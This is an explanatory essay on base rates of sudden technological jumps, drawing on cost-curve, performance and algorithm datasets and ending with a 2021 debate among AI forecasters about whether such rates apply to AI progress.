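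Sempere also did not choose a metric in advance. In his reasons, he cites the price of aluminium, the efficiency of rockets, the speed of car production and the amount of petroleum used. In several cases, including aviation and spaceflight, he cites no measurable quantity. A technology could therefore qualify through a jump in whichever aspect stood out in its history.

One critic thought that any development can look continuous in hindsight. Sempere answered that if he had been too ready to see continuity, his count of 12 out of 50 would be a lower bound. That is true for errors in that direction, but his freedom to choose the metric and his interest in discontinuities both push the count up. A second rater using metrics chosen in advance could show which effect is larger.

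Sempere also examined histories of different lengths. In his database, furniture dates back to about 30,000 BC, while PCR starts in 1971. The 24 percent is the share of technologies that jumped at any time in their histories, so it is not a yearly rate.

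## Large collections of measured trends

Sempere's list includes technologies that progressed smoothly, but he rated them without measuring them. Other researchers have compiled measurements for dozens of technologies at a time, usually to forecast costs or to advise managers about competing products. Because these researchers didn't choose technologies that had advanced suddenly, their data may supply the smooth cases that a search for jumps leaves out, although they did not count discontinuities by the ten-year standard.

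### Cost curves

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, gathered cost histories for 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy sources. They included every series they could find that had cost and production figures for at least ten consecutive years, as long as one "unit" of the product meant the same thing throughout. The series cover 10 to 39 years, with all costs adjusted for inflation.

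They used the data to compare formulas for predicting costs by hindcasting, which means fitting a formula to the data up to some past date and checking its forecasts against what happened later. One formula was a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by the same percentage every year. Another was Wright's law, in which cost falls by the same percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was nearly as good. Production usually grew exponentially, so it doubled at fairly regular intervals and the two laws made similar predictions.

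*How well do experience curves predict technological progress* (2017) found that when cost fell faster than Moore's law predicted, it usually also fell faster than Wright's law predicted, and by a similar amount. This suggests that sudden bursts of production do not explain most of these unexpectedly fast declines.

Nagy and colleagues concluded that technological progress is forecastable, and that computer hardware improves at a different speed from other technologies but its progress has the same shape. A formula can forecast well on average and still miss an occasional jump. To judge whether one year's change was a jump, a researcher also needs to know how much costs normally vary around their trend.

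### A model of ordinary progress

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress*, used mostly the same data to answer that question. Their simplest model can serve as a null model, which is a description of ordinary progress, noise included, against which to test a suspected jump. It has one equation:

log cost this year = log cost last year + drift + noise

On a logarithmic scale, equal steps represent equal percentage changes. A drift of −0.10 means that cost falls by about 10 percent in an average year. The noise varies randomly from year to year, and its standard deviation, K, measures its typical size. The noise accumulates because each year starts from where the last one ended, so a technology that gets ahead of its trend is expected to stay ahead by the same amount.

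A forecaster who has seen m yearly changes takes their average as the drift and adds it to the latest log cost. The forecast will miss partly because next year brings new noise, which has a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of K². The estimated drift will also be slightly wrong, which adds K²/m. The standard deviation of the error one year ahead is therefore:

K × √(1 + 1/m)

If a technology's log cost has fallen by an average of 0.10 a year over the last ten years, it must come in 1.0 below forecast next year for the technology to be ten years ahead of its trend. That is a cost about 63 percent lower than expected. If K is 0.15, the forecast error has a standard deviation of 0.157, so the jump is about 6.4 standard deviations. If K is 0.5, the same jump is only 1.9 standard deviations.

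Ten changes are too few to measure K precisely, so the errors follow a Student t distribution, which makes extreme errors more likely than the normal distribution does. Even so, if K is estimated at 0.15, noise alone would produce the jump only about once in 15,000 years. If K is 0.5, noise would produce one about every 23 years, so a researcher would learn very little from finding one.

In practice, a technology that improves by only 10 percent a year rarely has that much noise. Farmer and Lafond found that K is roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly improvement, or about 0.10 here. They knew of no reason to expect this relationship, but suggested that investors in technology might face a trade-off between risk and return, or that fast improvement might amplify fluctuations.

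The number of standard deviations in a ten-year jump still varies widely between technologies. The figures below come from the drift and K that Farmer and Lafond reported for each:

| | Average yearly fall in cost | K | Ten years of progress, in multiples of K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 39% | 0.24 | 21 |
| DRAM (computer memory chips) | 36% | 0.38 | 12 |
| DNA sequencing | 57% | 0.83 | 10 |
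| Solar modules | 10% | 0.15 | 7 |
| Primary magnesium | 4% | 0.09 | 4 |
| Primary aluminium | 2% | 0.08 | 2.5 |
| Corn in the United States | 2% | 0.17 | 1 |

Transistor costs would have to fall to less than 1 percent of the forecast to be ten years ahead of it. For primary aluminium, a cost 18 percent below the forecast would be enough, and noise alone gives about a one in five chance of at least one such year in the 40 years of data. In the 34 years of corn data, noise would produce about four such years. Most of these would be price swings unrelated to invention. AI Impacts avoids some of them by tracking records, since a price that falls back after a spike sets no new record.

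AI Impacts judged by eye whether a discontinuity was robust. Dividing the jump by K would quantify that judgement, but many historical records are too sparse for a useful estimate of K.

Forecast error also grows with the time since the last measurement. Its standard deviation τ years ahead is K × √(τ + τ²/m). With K = 0.15 and ten past changes (m = 10), this is 0.67 at ten years. If nobody had measured a technology for a decade, a result ten years ahead of its trend would be only 1.5 standard deviations from the forecast. The same lead after one year would be more than six standard deviations from the forecast.

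### How well the model fits

Farmer and Lafond tested the model by hindcasting on 53 technologies. They based each forecast on only five yearly changes, so that even short series could yield several forecasts. This gave 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead. About a fifth came from one 79-year series, the cost of American milk, but giving every technology equal weight made little difference to the results.

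The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice as large as it should have been. Farmer and Lafond got a close match by assuming that part of each year's noise carries over into the next:

change in log cost = drift + new noise + 0.63 × last year's new noise

They chose 0.63 for the carry-over because it matched the errors. Averaging separate estimates from each series gave only 0.25, too low to explain the errors, but most of the series were too short for good estimates. Some carry-over may come from recording costs as yearly average prices, which can create it even when the underlying noise is independent.

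The carry-over hardly affects the chance of a sudden jump. In the example with K at 0.15, the standard deviation of the one-year error stays at about 0.16, while that of the ten-year error rises from 0.67 to 0.89. A run of good years is therefore weaker evidence of a break in the trend than it would be if the years were independent.

The chance of a jump depends much more on whether the noise has fat tails, meaning that extreme years are more common than in a normal distribution. An improvement six standard deviations above average would happen about once in a billion years with normal noise, but about once in a thousand years with one of the fat-tailed distributions that Farmer and Lafond tried.

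They found little evidence of fat tails. In their simulations, fat-tailed noise increased the errors mostly in short forecasts, whereas the real errors were also too large in long ones. But jumps show up in short forecasts, where their final model fitted worst. The real errors one and two years ahead were visibly larger than the model predicted, although chance could explain the difference. The 53 series also contain only about 950 yearly changes. Even with fat tails, about one of these would be expected to reach six standard deviations, so a model could fit the typical errors well and still be badly wrong about how often jumps happen.

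Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that their data includes several clear trend changes, but they did not model or count them. They argue only that such changes are not large or common enough to make forecasting useless, which is compatible with an occasional large jump.

### The technologies left out

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen. They kept a technology only if its average yearly improvement was so large, compared with the noise in its data, that one at least as large would arise by chance less than 10 percent of the time.

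This way of selecting improving technologies could remove the ones that improved most suddenly. Suppose a product's cost stays flat for 20 years, except for one year in which it falls by 90 percent. That fall raises both the average improvement and the measured noise. The test divides the average by its standard error, and for a series with a single change the result is always exactly one, no matter how large the change is. That is too low to pass, so the researchers would drop the product for showing no significant improvement.

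There is no sign that this happened often. The 13 include crude oil, petrol, corn and cane sugar, whose costs mostly fluctuated, and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. Anyone who uses the remaining 53 to count jumps should still check the 13.

The published figures also limit how many jumps the 53 series can contain. An extreme year raises K, the noise measured for its series, so K sets a maximum size for any single change. On this basis, at most five of the series could include a year that jumped ten years ahead of their average trend: milk, electric ranges, primary magnesium and two series for aluminium.

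The standard can miss jumps that AI Impacts' definition would count, because the average trend includes the jump itself. If progress was slow before a jump, the jump could be ten years ahead of the earlier trend without being ten years ahead of the average. Many of the series are also too short for a fair test, and half cover 15 years or fewer. In a series with ten yearly changes, a year that contained all the progress would be only nine years ahead of the average trend.

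The 48 technologies are not independent either. Farmer and Lafond classify 39 of the 53 as chemicals, a group in which they include metals, and many of the series come from a 1972 book by the Boston Consulting Group. Low-density polyethylene, a common plastic, appears twice. The collection is good evidence that the unit costs of industrial chemicals rarely fall by ten years' worth of progress at once, but it is much weaker evidence about technology in general.

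### Steps and waits

Management researchers have more often described progress as a series of steps. Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson argued in 1986 that long periods of incremental change end in breakthroughs, which either build on established firms' skills or make those skills obsolete. According to AcaWiki's *Technological discontinuities and organizational environments*, the article contributed to what became the dominant approach to patterns of innovation.

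Tushman and Anderson's cases included the cement and minicomputer industries. In a 1990 follow-up, they studied cement from 1888, glass from 1893 and minicomputers from 1958, each until about 1980. They found that the breakthrough never became the industry's standard design, which fits Korzekwa's observation that the first version of a technology usually has little practical use. One of their hypotheses, according to the online notes *Technological Discontinuities and Dominant Design* (2012), was that most of a technology's lifetime improvement happens outside the periods of incremental change. Even if this is true of their industries, we can't tell from a few industries how common breakthroughs are.

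Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, collected data on a larger sample of 26 technologies in six markets: lighting, computer memory, monitors, printers, data transfer and car batteries. One technology had only a single measurement, which left 25. For each market, they chose the feature that customers cared about most, such as the light a lamp produces per watt or the energy a battery stores per kilogram. They then recorded the best performance of any product on sale each year, and obtained figures for 804 of a possible 901 years.

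The "step and wait" model treats performance as flat between sudden rises. It predicts the length of the next wait and the size of the next step from the technology's own history, data on the other technologies, when the technology entered the market, and how many rivals it had.

Sood and colleagues fitted the step and wait model and eight others to the earlier data, then compared their predictions for the last five years. Step and wait had the lowest typical error and made the best or equal best predictions for 10 of the 25 technologies. The researchers concluded that Moore's law does not hold across markets. Even magnetic storage took 28 months to double its performance, compared with 18 months in the popular version of the law.

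The result is weaker evidence for sudden progress than it appears. When the models used only past performance, the second most accurate one predicted no improvement for five years. Its typical error was 0.24, compared with 0.20 for the step-and-wait model and 0.45 for steady exponential growth. The step-and-wait model may have been most accurate largely because the best product on sale often stays the same for several years.

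Sood and colleagues also counted any improvement as a step, "however small", and assumed that no minor improvements happened between steps. A step is therefore not a discontinuity, and an average step is not ahead of the trend. For incandescent bulbs, the model has efficiency rising by about 12 percent after an average wait of nearly 20 years, so the step delivers only the progress expected over that wait.

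One can use the average steps and waits to work out how large a step would have to be to put each technology ten years ahead of its trend:

| | Average step | Average wait | Step needed to be ten years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incandescent bulbs | 1.1 times | 19.7 years | 1.2 times |
| Galvanic cell batteries | 1.4 times | 5.7 years | 2.5 times |
| LCD monitors | 1.6 times | 3.3 years | 7.5 times |
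| Magnetic storage | 1.4 times | 1.3 years | 23 times |
| Fibre optics | 8.9 times | 1.9 years | 1 million times |

Fibre optics improved in much larger steps than incandescent bulbs, but a fibre link would have to become a million times faster at once to count as a discontinuity, whereas a bulb would only have to be slightly better than usual. Sood and colleagues also found that recent technologies tend to take larger steps after shorter waits. These steps don't necessarily mean that progress is becoming more abrupt, because faster progress also increases the improvement needed to get ten years ahead of the trend.

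### Algorithms

An algorithm is a procedure for solving a problem, such as sorting a list, and a better one can suddenly make the same computer solve that problem much faster. In 2010 a panel of scientific advisers to the American president said that in many areas, better algorithms had improved performance far more than faster processors had. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, point out that the evidence came from a single example, programs for solving linear equations and similar problems. To find out whether that example was typical, they compiled a list of problems without considering how much progress each had seen.

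The researchers looked at courses at 20 leading universities and chose 11 areas of computer science, such as cryptography and robotics. For each area, they took one widely used textbook from every decade since the 1960s, where one existed, 57 in total. The textbooks discuss 113 families of algorithms, where a family is all the algorithms that solve the same problem. A family stayed in the sample even if nobody had improved on its first algorithm. They excluded teaching exercises that had never been the subject of a research paper, and algorithms that give only approximate answers.

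They measured progress by how quickly the number of operations grows as the problem gets larger. One problem in their sample is finding the stretch of a list of numbers with the largest sum. When Ulf Grenander posed it in 1977, the obvious method took about n³ operations for a list of n numbers. He soon reduced this to n², and Michael Shamos then reduced it to n log n. In 1982 Joseph Kadane found a method that takes about n operations, and nobody has improved on that rate since.

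For a list of a million numbers, these three steps made the calculation about a million times, 50,000 times and 20 times faster. For a list of a thousand, they made it only about 1,000, 100 and 10 times faster. An algorithm's progress therefore has no single size, and the average yearly rates depend on the size of problem one has in mind:

| Problem size | Median improvement per year | Share of families that improved faster than hardware |
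|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

Just under half of the algorithm families showed little or no improvement, even for large problems. Another 14 percent improved by more than 1,000 percent a year on average, usually because a better algorithm made a previously hopeless problem solvable. The rest were in between. Sherry and Thompson describe hardware progress as smooth and algorithmic progress as "large, but infrequent improvements". They found 163 improvements, an average of 1.44 per family.

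Most of the huge improvements still would not count as discontinuities. AI Impacts requires a trend to have two earlier records, so the first improvement in a family cannot count, however large. Families average only about two and a half record-setting algorithms in total, so many should be classified as neither smooth nor discontinuous.

Sherry and Thompson calculated something close to a base rate of steps. They divided the number of times an improvement of a given kind happened by the number of times it could have happened, counting each algorithm family once a year. Between 1940 and 2019, the chance in a given year was 1.55 percent that an n³ algorithm would improve to n² and 0.5 percent that an n² algorithm would improve to n. These figures have a proper denominator and a fixed period, but they describe changes in mathematical form, which could bring users large or small gains.

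A family can also stop improving because no better algorithm is possible. In *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds*, Liu (2021) investigated why fewer families had improved in the decades since the 1970s. Liu compared the best known algorithms with mathematical limits on how fast any algorithm for the same problem could be, and found that only a few problems still had a large gap between the two. A family that has reached its limit cannot show a jump, so counting the years after that as smooth progress would make jumps look rarer than they were while improvement was still possible.

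The improvements are also theoretical and may overstate the gain in practice. As far as Sherry and Thompson know, nobody has implemented a famous fast method for multiplying matrices, because it would save time only on impractically large problems. They could check for this problem in 65 percent of the families and found hardly any systematic effect, though they warn that the effect could be larger in the rest. Users may also have switched from a slow exact method to a fast approximate one long before the exact method improved, in which case the improvement would have changed little for them.

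### Why the answers differ

Part of the disagreement between these collections comes from comparing averages with records. Suppose a factory finds a way to halve the cost of a product whose cost has been falling by 3 percent a year, and a tenth of all production switches to the new method each year. The lowest cost on record immediately falls by about 23 years' worth of progress, but the average cost falls by only 5 percent in the first year, or less than two years' worth. Farmer and Lafond's series are often averages over a year, while Sood and colleagues recorded the best product on sale, so an invention that looks sudden in Sood's data could look gradual in Farmer and Lafond's.

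The average is useful to buyers who want to know what they will pay. Someone worried about what the most advanced system can do needs the record, because relying on averages would lead them to underestimate the chance of a jump.

A sudden improvement in one technology may also have little effect on the whole market. Sood and Tellis describe how gas-discharge lamps stagnated for almost 20 years and fell behind arc-discharge lamps, then regained the lead with one substantial improvement. If, for illustration, gas lamps went from 60 to 100 units of light per watt while arc lamps stood at 90, gas lamps improved by 67 percent, but the best lamp available improved by only 11 percent. Steady improvement in one technology can also cause a sudden change in the whole market, as it did when aeroplanes became able to cross the Atlantic.

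Sherry and Thompson's yearly rates are also averages, which don't show when the improvement happened. A single millionfold jump in a 40-year period averages 41 percent a year, the same as steady growth at that rate. Other collections publish only averages. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017) cites improvement rates that Benson and Magee calculated in 2015 for 28 technological domains, and a researcher would need the underlying data to tell whether any of the domains had jumped.

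### Which curves survive

All of these collections depend on what somebody recorded. Nagy and colleagues chose their technologies by which data were available, and people are more likely to keep publishing a series that follows a neat curve. For example, the chip industry has tracked Moore's law closely because it is regular, and Sood and colleagues cite Gordon Moore's own suggestion that chip makers invested heavily to keep up with it. People have little reason to publish yearly figures for a product that improved once and then never again.

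The conditions for inclusion also favour smooth progress. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten years of data without a gap, but a technology that is changing abruptly may be hard to measure consistently, and its makers may keep their costs secret. They also required the unit to stay the same. If an invention changes the product so much that the old unit no longer makes sense, the series ends and a new one begins, so neither contains the jump.

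This bias is the opposite of the one in AI Impacts' search. Suppose that 10 percent of technologies have had a discontinuity, but that smooth ones are twice as likely to have a usable series. Discontinuities would appear in about 5 percent of the series. If smooth technologies were five times as likely to have one, the share would be about 2 percent.

Nobody has measured how strong this effect is. A researcher could estimate it by taking a random sample of technologies, recording which have a usable cost or performance series, and checking the rest for jumps using other evidence, such as old catalogues or test reports. If jumps were much more common among the technologies without a series, the smoothness of the published curves would partly reflect which curves people publish.

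## From counts to a yearly rate

AI Impacts' 32 percent and Sempere's 24 percent cover each technology's whole history, which may be a few decades or thousands of years. A forecast for a fixed period needs a yearly rate, which is the number of discontinuities divided by the exposure (the total years during which the technologies in a sample could have shown one). Different ways of counting those years can produce rates that differ by a factor of a hundred.

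### Five rates from 38 trends

AI Impacts reports at least five rates from the same set of trends:

| Rate | What it counts | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | Trends with at least one large robust discontinuity | All 38 trends |
| 0.1% a year | Large robust discontinuities | Years in each trend, with the results averaged over trends |
| 1.4% | Large robust discontinuities | New data points in each trend, averaged in the same way |
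| 14% | Progress made in large robust discontinuities | All progress in each trend, averaged in the same way |
| 0.02% a year | All discontinuities, including small and non-robust ones | The years of all the trends added together |

The 32 percent figure is not adjusted for how long each trend lasted. The 14 percent figure does not depend on time either, but Grace treats it as the chance that a given level of progress arrives as part of a large robust discontinuity. That makes it relevant to someone who cares about one milestone, whenever it comes.

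The 1.4 percent depends on how often people set or report records. The airspeed record had 60 entries in about 50 years before the jump of 1956, while the bridge record had 19 entries over 2,000 years. If a forecaster applied the 1.4 percent to a metric with a new record every year, the chance of a large robust discontinuity in 20 years would be 25 percent, compared with 2 percent at a rate of 0.1 percent a year. The two rates are equivalent only for a metric with a new record about once every 14 years.

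The two yearly rates are further apart than they look, because only 14 of the 88 discontinuities were large and robust. The pooled rate for these 14 is about 0.003 percent a year, roughly a thirtieth of the average over trends. Averaging and pooling can give very different results. For example, if one trend had one jump in 100 years and another had none in 9,900 years, their yearly rates would be 1 percent and zero, which average 0.5 percent. Pooling them would give one jump in 10,000 years, or 0.01 percent.

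In the real data, the very long trend is the altitude reached by man-made means, which starts in 350,000 BC with a record of 25 metres. A rate of 0.02 percent implies that the 88 discontinuities came from roughly 440,000 years of exposure, so this one trend accounts for most of those years. Without it, the pooled rate would be roughly 0.15 percent. Those early years should hardly count as exposure, because a jump in altitude in 200,000 BC would have left no trace for researchers to find.

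The average over trends has the opposite weakness, because a short trend counts as much as a long one. The superconductor record had one large robust discontinuity in about 80 years, or more than 1 percent a year. By rough arithmetic, this one trend accounts for at least a third of the average. Both yearly rates also count the Pyramid of Djoser three times. Grace notes that anyone can define more trends like the ones she studied, so she finds the number of events more interesting than the absolute number of discontinuities.

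### Waiting for the first jump

To estimate a yearly rate, Sempere (2020), in *Techprior database broad vs specific categories*, dates the start and the first big jump of each of his 12 big cases. PCR took 13 years to its first big jump, from 1971 to 1984, while petroleum took 3,850 years, from 2000 BC to 1850. The average wait is 1,055 years, which corresponds to about 0.1 percent a year.

Sempere thought that including technologies with ancient histories distorted this average. The earliest big jump in his database was printing in 1450, and the next was petroleum in 1850, which suggested to him that jumps had once been uncommon. He therefore left out printing and counted from 1750, his date for the start of the Industrial Revolution, or from when the technology began if that was later. The big jumps in the other 11 technologies came after 13, 31, 32, 47, 65, 92, 100, 136, 138, 152 and 163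 years. The average is 88 years, which gives a rate of about 1 percent a year.

That 1 percent describes only technologies that did jump. Hearing aids went from 1750 to 2020 without a big jump, and the calculation ignores those 270 years. Suppose someone switches on 100 light bulbs and watches them for 100 hours. Ten burn out, after 50 hours on average, and the other 90 burn for 9,000 hours between them. The failure rate is therefore 10 failures in 9,500 hours, or about 0.1 percent an hour. Counting only the ten bulbs that failed would give 2 percent an hour, but at that rate about 86 of the 100 bulbs would have burned out.

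Statisticians call this situation censoring. Observation stopped before the event happened, so we know only that the wait was longer than the time observed, which for hearing aids is 270 years.

The average wait among technologies that jumped mostly reflects the length of Sempere's observation period. If jumps are rare and come at random times, they fall on average halfway through the period, whatever their exact rate. For his 11 technologies, the halfway point to 2020 comes after 92 years on average. The actual average wait was 88 years, so it contains almost no information about the rate.

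### Adding the technologies that did not jump

Sempere's original database also gives start dates for most of the other 38 technologies, so the rate can include their years without a big jump. Counting from 1750, or from the technology's start if later, those years add up to about 8,560 by 2020. The 11 technologies that jumped took a combined 969 years to do so. The corrected rate is therefore 11 jumps in about 9,530 years, or 0.12 percent a year.

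This calculation uses Sempere's ratings and treats technologies with only a medium or small jump as not having jumped. It stops counting a technology's years at its first big jump and leaves out printing. Six technologies, including cryptography and calendars, have no start date, so it uses the earliest date he listed for each. Dropping these six would raise the rate to about 0.14 percent. Sampling error matters more, because with only 11 jumps, the 95 percent confidence interval for the rate runs from about 0.06 to 0.2 percent.

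The same database can produce four very different rates:

| Technologies included | Counting starts | Jumps | Exposure in years | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only those that jumped | At the first date | 12 | 12,658 | 0.09% |
| Only those that jumped | In 1750 or later | 11 | 969 | 1.1% |
| All | At the first date | 12 | About 126,000 | 0.01% |
| All | In 1750 or later | 11 | About 9,530 | 0.12% |

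The lowest rate has the same problem as AI Impacts' pooled figure. Half of its exposure comes from furniture and ceramics, which Sempere dates to about 30,000 BC. The 0.09 percent figure is close to the corrected rate only because two errors happen to cancel. Leaving out every technology that didn't jump raises the figure, and including thousands of years of ancient history lowers it.

Sempere also estimated a rate of 0.1 percent a year for large robust discontinuities, by multiplying a roughly 10 percent chance that a technology ever has one by 1 percent a year. This accounts for technologies that never jump, but it still relies on the 88-year average. The same method applied to all big jumps would give 24 percent of 1.1 percent, or about 0.27 percent a year, more than twice the corrected rate. If a third of the big jumps are large and robust, as Sempere assumed, their corrected rate is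 about 0.04 percent a year.

### Turning a rate into a forecast

If the yearly rate stays constant, the chance of at least one jump is:

chance = 1 − exp(−rate × years)

The exponential term is the chance of getting through the whole period without a jump. The rates above give these forecasts:

| Yearly rate | What it describes | Chance in 20 years | Chance in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | Any discontinuity, pooled over AI Impacts' trends | 0.4% | 1% |
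| 0.04% | A large robust discontinuity, from Sempere's corrected rate | 0.8% | 2% |
| 0.1% | A large robust discontinuity, averaged over AI Impacts' trends | 2% | 5% |
| 0.12% | A big jump, from Sempere's corrected rate | 2% | 6% |
| 1% | A big jump, from only the technologies that jumped | 18% | 39% |

For low rates, the formula gives almost the same result as multiplying the rate by the number of years. At 1 percent a year, multiplying gives 50 percent after 50 years and 100 percent after 100. These figures are too high because multiplying counts some technologies twice.

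The 18 percent applies only to a technology that is certain to jump eventually, and nobody knows that in advance. The 2 percent is also consistent with AI Impacts' finding that 32 percent of its trends had a large robust discontinuity. At 0.1 percent a year, a trend would need about 385 years to reach a 32 percent chance of one.

### Whether the rate is constant

Sempere's dates don't fit a constant rate very well. Dividing the corrected exposure into three periods gives:

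| Period | Exposure in years | Big jumps | Expected at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1750–1849 | 3,060 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 1850–1959 | 4,176 | 10 | 4.8 |
| 1960–2020 | 2,293 | 1 | 2.6 |

The rate is 0.24 percent a year in the middle period and 0.04 percent after 1960, which imply chances of about 5 percent and 1 percent over 20 years. The contrast is probably exaggerated, because the periods were chosen after looking at the dates, and the first ends just before petroleum's jump in 1850. Sempere also rated the steam engine as only a possible medium jump, although he thought James Watt's improvements seemed dramatic. Rating it as big would put a jump in the first period. A single jump since 1960 is also compatible with almost any rate up to that of the middle period.

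AI Impacts' data has a similar pattern. Nine of its ten large robust events happened between 1858 and 1987, and the tenth was the Pyramid of Djoser. Grace found that most discontinuities came after 1800, possibly because progress sped up or because older data is too poor to reveal earlier ones. The rate has not obviously increased since 1800, and seven of the nine robust events since 1900 happened by 1960. If each event were equally likely to fall in either half of the period from 1900 to 2020, at least seven would fall in the first half about 9 percent of the time. Some records also end early, such as airspeed in 1976, so there were fewer chances to find a jump in the second half.

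Comparing trends with each other also tests the assumption. If the 88 discontinuities had been spread over the 38 trends at random, only about four trends would have had none, but AI Impacts found none in 18. Discontinuities are therefore concentrated in certain trends, and a formula that gives every trend the same rate will overstate the chance of at least one discontinuity in a typical trend.

The large robust discontinuities don't show this clustering. Spreading 14 of them at random would leave about 26 trends with none, 10 with one and two with more than one, which is what AI Impacts found. The close match shouldn't be given much weight, since three of the 14 come from the same pyramid. The trends also differ greatly in length. The altitude trend covers 350,000 years and the superconductivity trend about 80, yet each had one large robust discontinuity. Most of the early years apparently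 add very little chance of finding a jump, so a rate based on recent centuries is more useful for forecasting than one that includes prehistory.

### How much one technology covers

A base rate also depends on how broad each technology in the sample is. Suppose a field contains ten independent trends, each with a 3 percent chance of jumping over some period. The chance that at least one jumps is:

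1 − 0.97¹⁰ = 26 percent

Using this 26 percent for a single trend would give an estimate almost nine times too high. The chance for the field is lower if the trends tend to jump together, and falls to 3 percent if they always do.

Korzekwa had this effect in mind when he objected that Sempere's list mixed broad fields with narrow ones. Sempere checked by asking whether each field had more than one broad subcategory and whether it felt broad to him. Sempere classified 21 fields as broad and 29 as narrow:

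| | Big jump | Medium | Small | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad fields | 24% | 29% | 14% | 33% |
| Narrow fields | 24% | 10% | 28% | 38% |

Big jumps were about equally common in both groups, at five of 21 and seven of 29. Medium jumps were more common in broad fields, which Sempere thought somewhat consistent with Korzekwa's argument. He suggested that a broad field has more places for a jump to happen, but a jump in one part improves the whole field by less. The two effects could cancel out for big jumps.

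The groups are also too small to rule out a large difference. The 95 percent Wilson interval runs from 11 to 45 percent for broad fields and from 12 to 42 percent for narrow ones. Some classifications are debatable, since Sempere counted aluminium as broad but spaceflight and radio as narrow. The equal shares therefore don't show that a forecaster can ignore breadth. A rate for whole fields may be a poor guide to one trend within a field, and a rate for single trends will usually understate the chance of a jump somewhere in the field.

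### Technologies without data

The calculations so far assume that every technology's outcome is known. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers draw 50 technologies at random but find usable data for only 20, of which four jumped. The share of all 50 that jumped could be anywhere from 8 percent, if none of the other 30 did, to 68 percent, if all did.

These limits are 60 percentage points apart because 60 percent of the outcomes are missing. Finding data for ten of the 30 technologies without it would reduce the gap to 40 points, whatever the data showed. Adding more technologies to the sample would not narrow the gap if data were missing for the same share of them. Researchers can also narrow the limits with a stated assumption. For example, if the 30 technologies jumped between half and twice as often as the measured ones, the share is between 14 and 32 percent.

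The bounds for Sempere's list are even wider using only measurements. AI Impacts had investigated eight of his 50 technologies and found large robust discontinuities in three. With no assumption about the other 42, the share among the 50 could be from 6 to 90 percent. Sempere's figure of 8 percent is near the bottom of this range because he judged most of the others from encyclopedia entries. His judgments are better than no information, but the estimate depends mostly on them.

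A yearly rate makes better use of technologies with incomplete records. If reliable data for a technology begins in 1900, researchers can include the years since then and any jumps in that time, without deciding what happened earlier. They should choose the starting year by data quality, not by when a jump occurred. If they tend to find good records only around famous breakthroughs, they will count the jumps but miss many of the years without jumps, and the rate will be too high.

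## Applying a base rate to AI

A forecaster who has a base rate must still decide how much weight to give it when the technology is AI. Several researchers debated this in writing in September 2021. Rohin Shah proposed starting from a chance of about 5 percent and adjusting it only for a specific reason. Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on risks from advanced AI, thought a forecaster could learn very little about AI from a rate for technology in general.

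Shah chose 5 percent for illustration, supposing that one technology in 20 had made the kind of jump they were discussing. If a random sentence generator produced the claim that a certain American has a fake skeleton hidden in her home, Shah would give it less than a 10 percent chance, knowing only that most people don't have one. He would raise the figure a little on learning that she loves Halloween, and a lot on learning that she runs a haunted house every year. He knew of no fact about AI that should change his estimate as much as the haunted house would in this example.

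### New physics and human-level intelligence

Bensinger replied by imagining an alien in 1800 who announced that entirely new physics would one day let people build bombs able to level cities. Bensinger thought the history of ship and building sizes would be almost useless for estimating how likely such a bomb would be to destroy the Earth as well, and that even a little uncertain reasoning about physics would be more useful.

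Shah partly agreed. He thought 5 percent was a sensible answer for someone in 1800 who didn't know how the bomb worked, but that learning it relied on new physics should change the answer and would make any reference class harder to use. He doubted that AI involved anything comparable, because he saw no reason to treat the human brain as different in kind from existing neural networks, the programs behind modern AI. He thought the first AI with human-level intelligence was no more special, for predicting jumps, than the first bridge longer than ten metres.

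Bensinger considered human-level intelligence a special case. People can do particle physics and biochemistry, although neither was part of the environment in which their brains evolved. He expected AI to generalise in the same way at some point. He therefore thought forecasters should estimate the effects of the first such system from what we know about that kind of reasoning, not from the fact that earlier technologies, such as steam engines and telescopes, didn't take over the world. He compared relying on the general rate to entering a bookshop and worrying that it might not have a certain book because most shops don't sell books.

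Bensinger's argument is strongest on how powerful a technology will be once it works. A base rate of discontinuities depends on how far each new version is ahead of the previous one. Physics determined the energy of an atomic bomb, but the bomb was a discontinuity because no weapon of intermediate power came before it. By measuring existing AI systems, researchers can partly check whether systems of intermediate ability come before more powerful ones.

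Some participants looked to human evolution for evidence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI could arrive suddenly, put natural selection, humans and human-level AI in one group, though he thought the data too scarce for a proper outside view. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who expected gradual progress, asked why the group left out chimpanzees and present-day AI. AI Impacts had already considered the argument that humans are far more successful than other apes despite a small evolutionary distance. It replied that evolution was not selecting for skills like physics, so the human case may not show what happens when engineers aim directly at an ability. It also thought that humans might owe their success less to individual intelligence than to language and other ways of sharing innovations.

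Richard Ngo, another participant, found it fairly convincing that facts about physics have little to do with facts about intelligence. But he thought history could still show that great leaps of insight are rare, which would make a path to advanced AI without such leaps more likely. History could also show that people tend to overestimate the difference between old and new technologies. Bensinger answered that neither lesson would help anyone estimate the power of a nuclear bomb.

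### Effort and the boundaries of a field

Christiano's main argument for gradual progress was that many people will work on something if it is obviously valuable. He thought that in fields with a lot of spending, most progress is gradual by most measures, because people have already found the easy improvements. A new approach usually starts out worse than the old one. In a small field, nobody may notice it until it takes the lead, but in a large one, people start investing in it well before then, and observers can see it gradually catching up. Christiano expected AI progress to become less jumpy as the field grew.

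He still put the chance of a fast takeoff, in which the world economy doubles in one year without first having doubled over four years, at about 30 percent. He gave Yudkowsky's more extreme scenario 10 to 20 percent. These events differ from a discontinuity in one metric, so his figures are not directly comparable with Shah's 5 percent.

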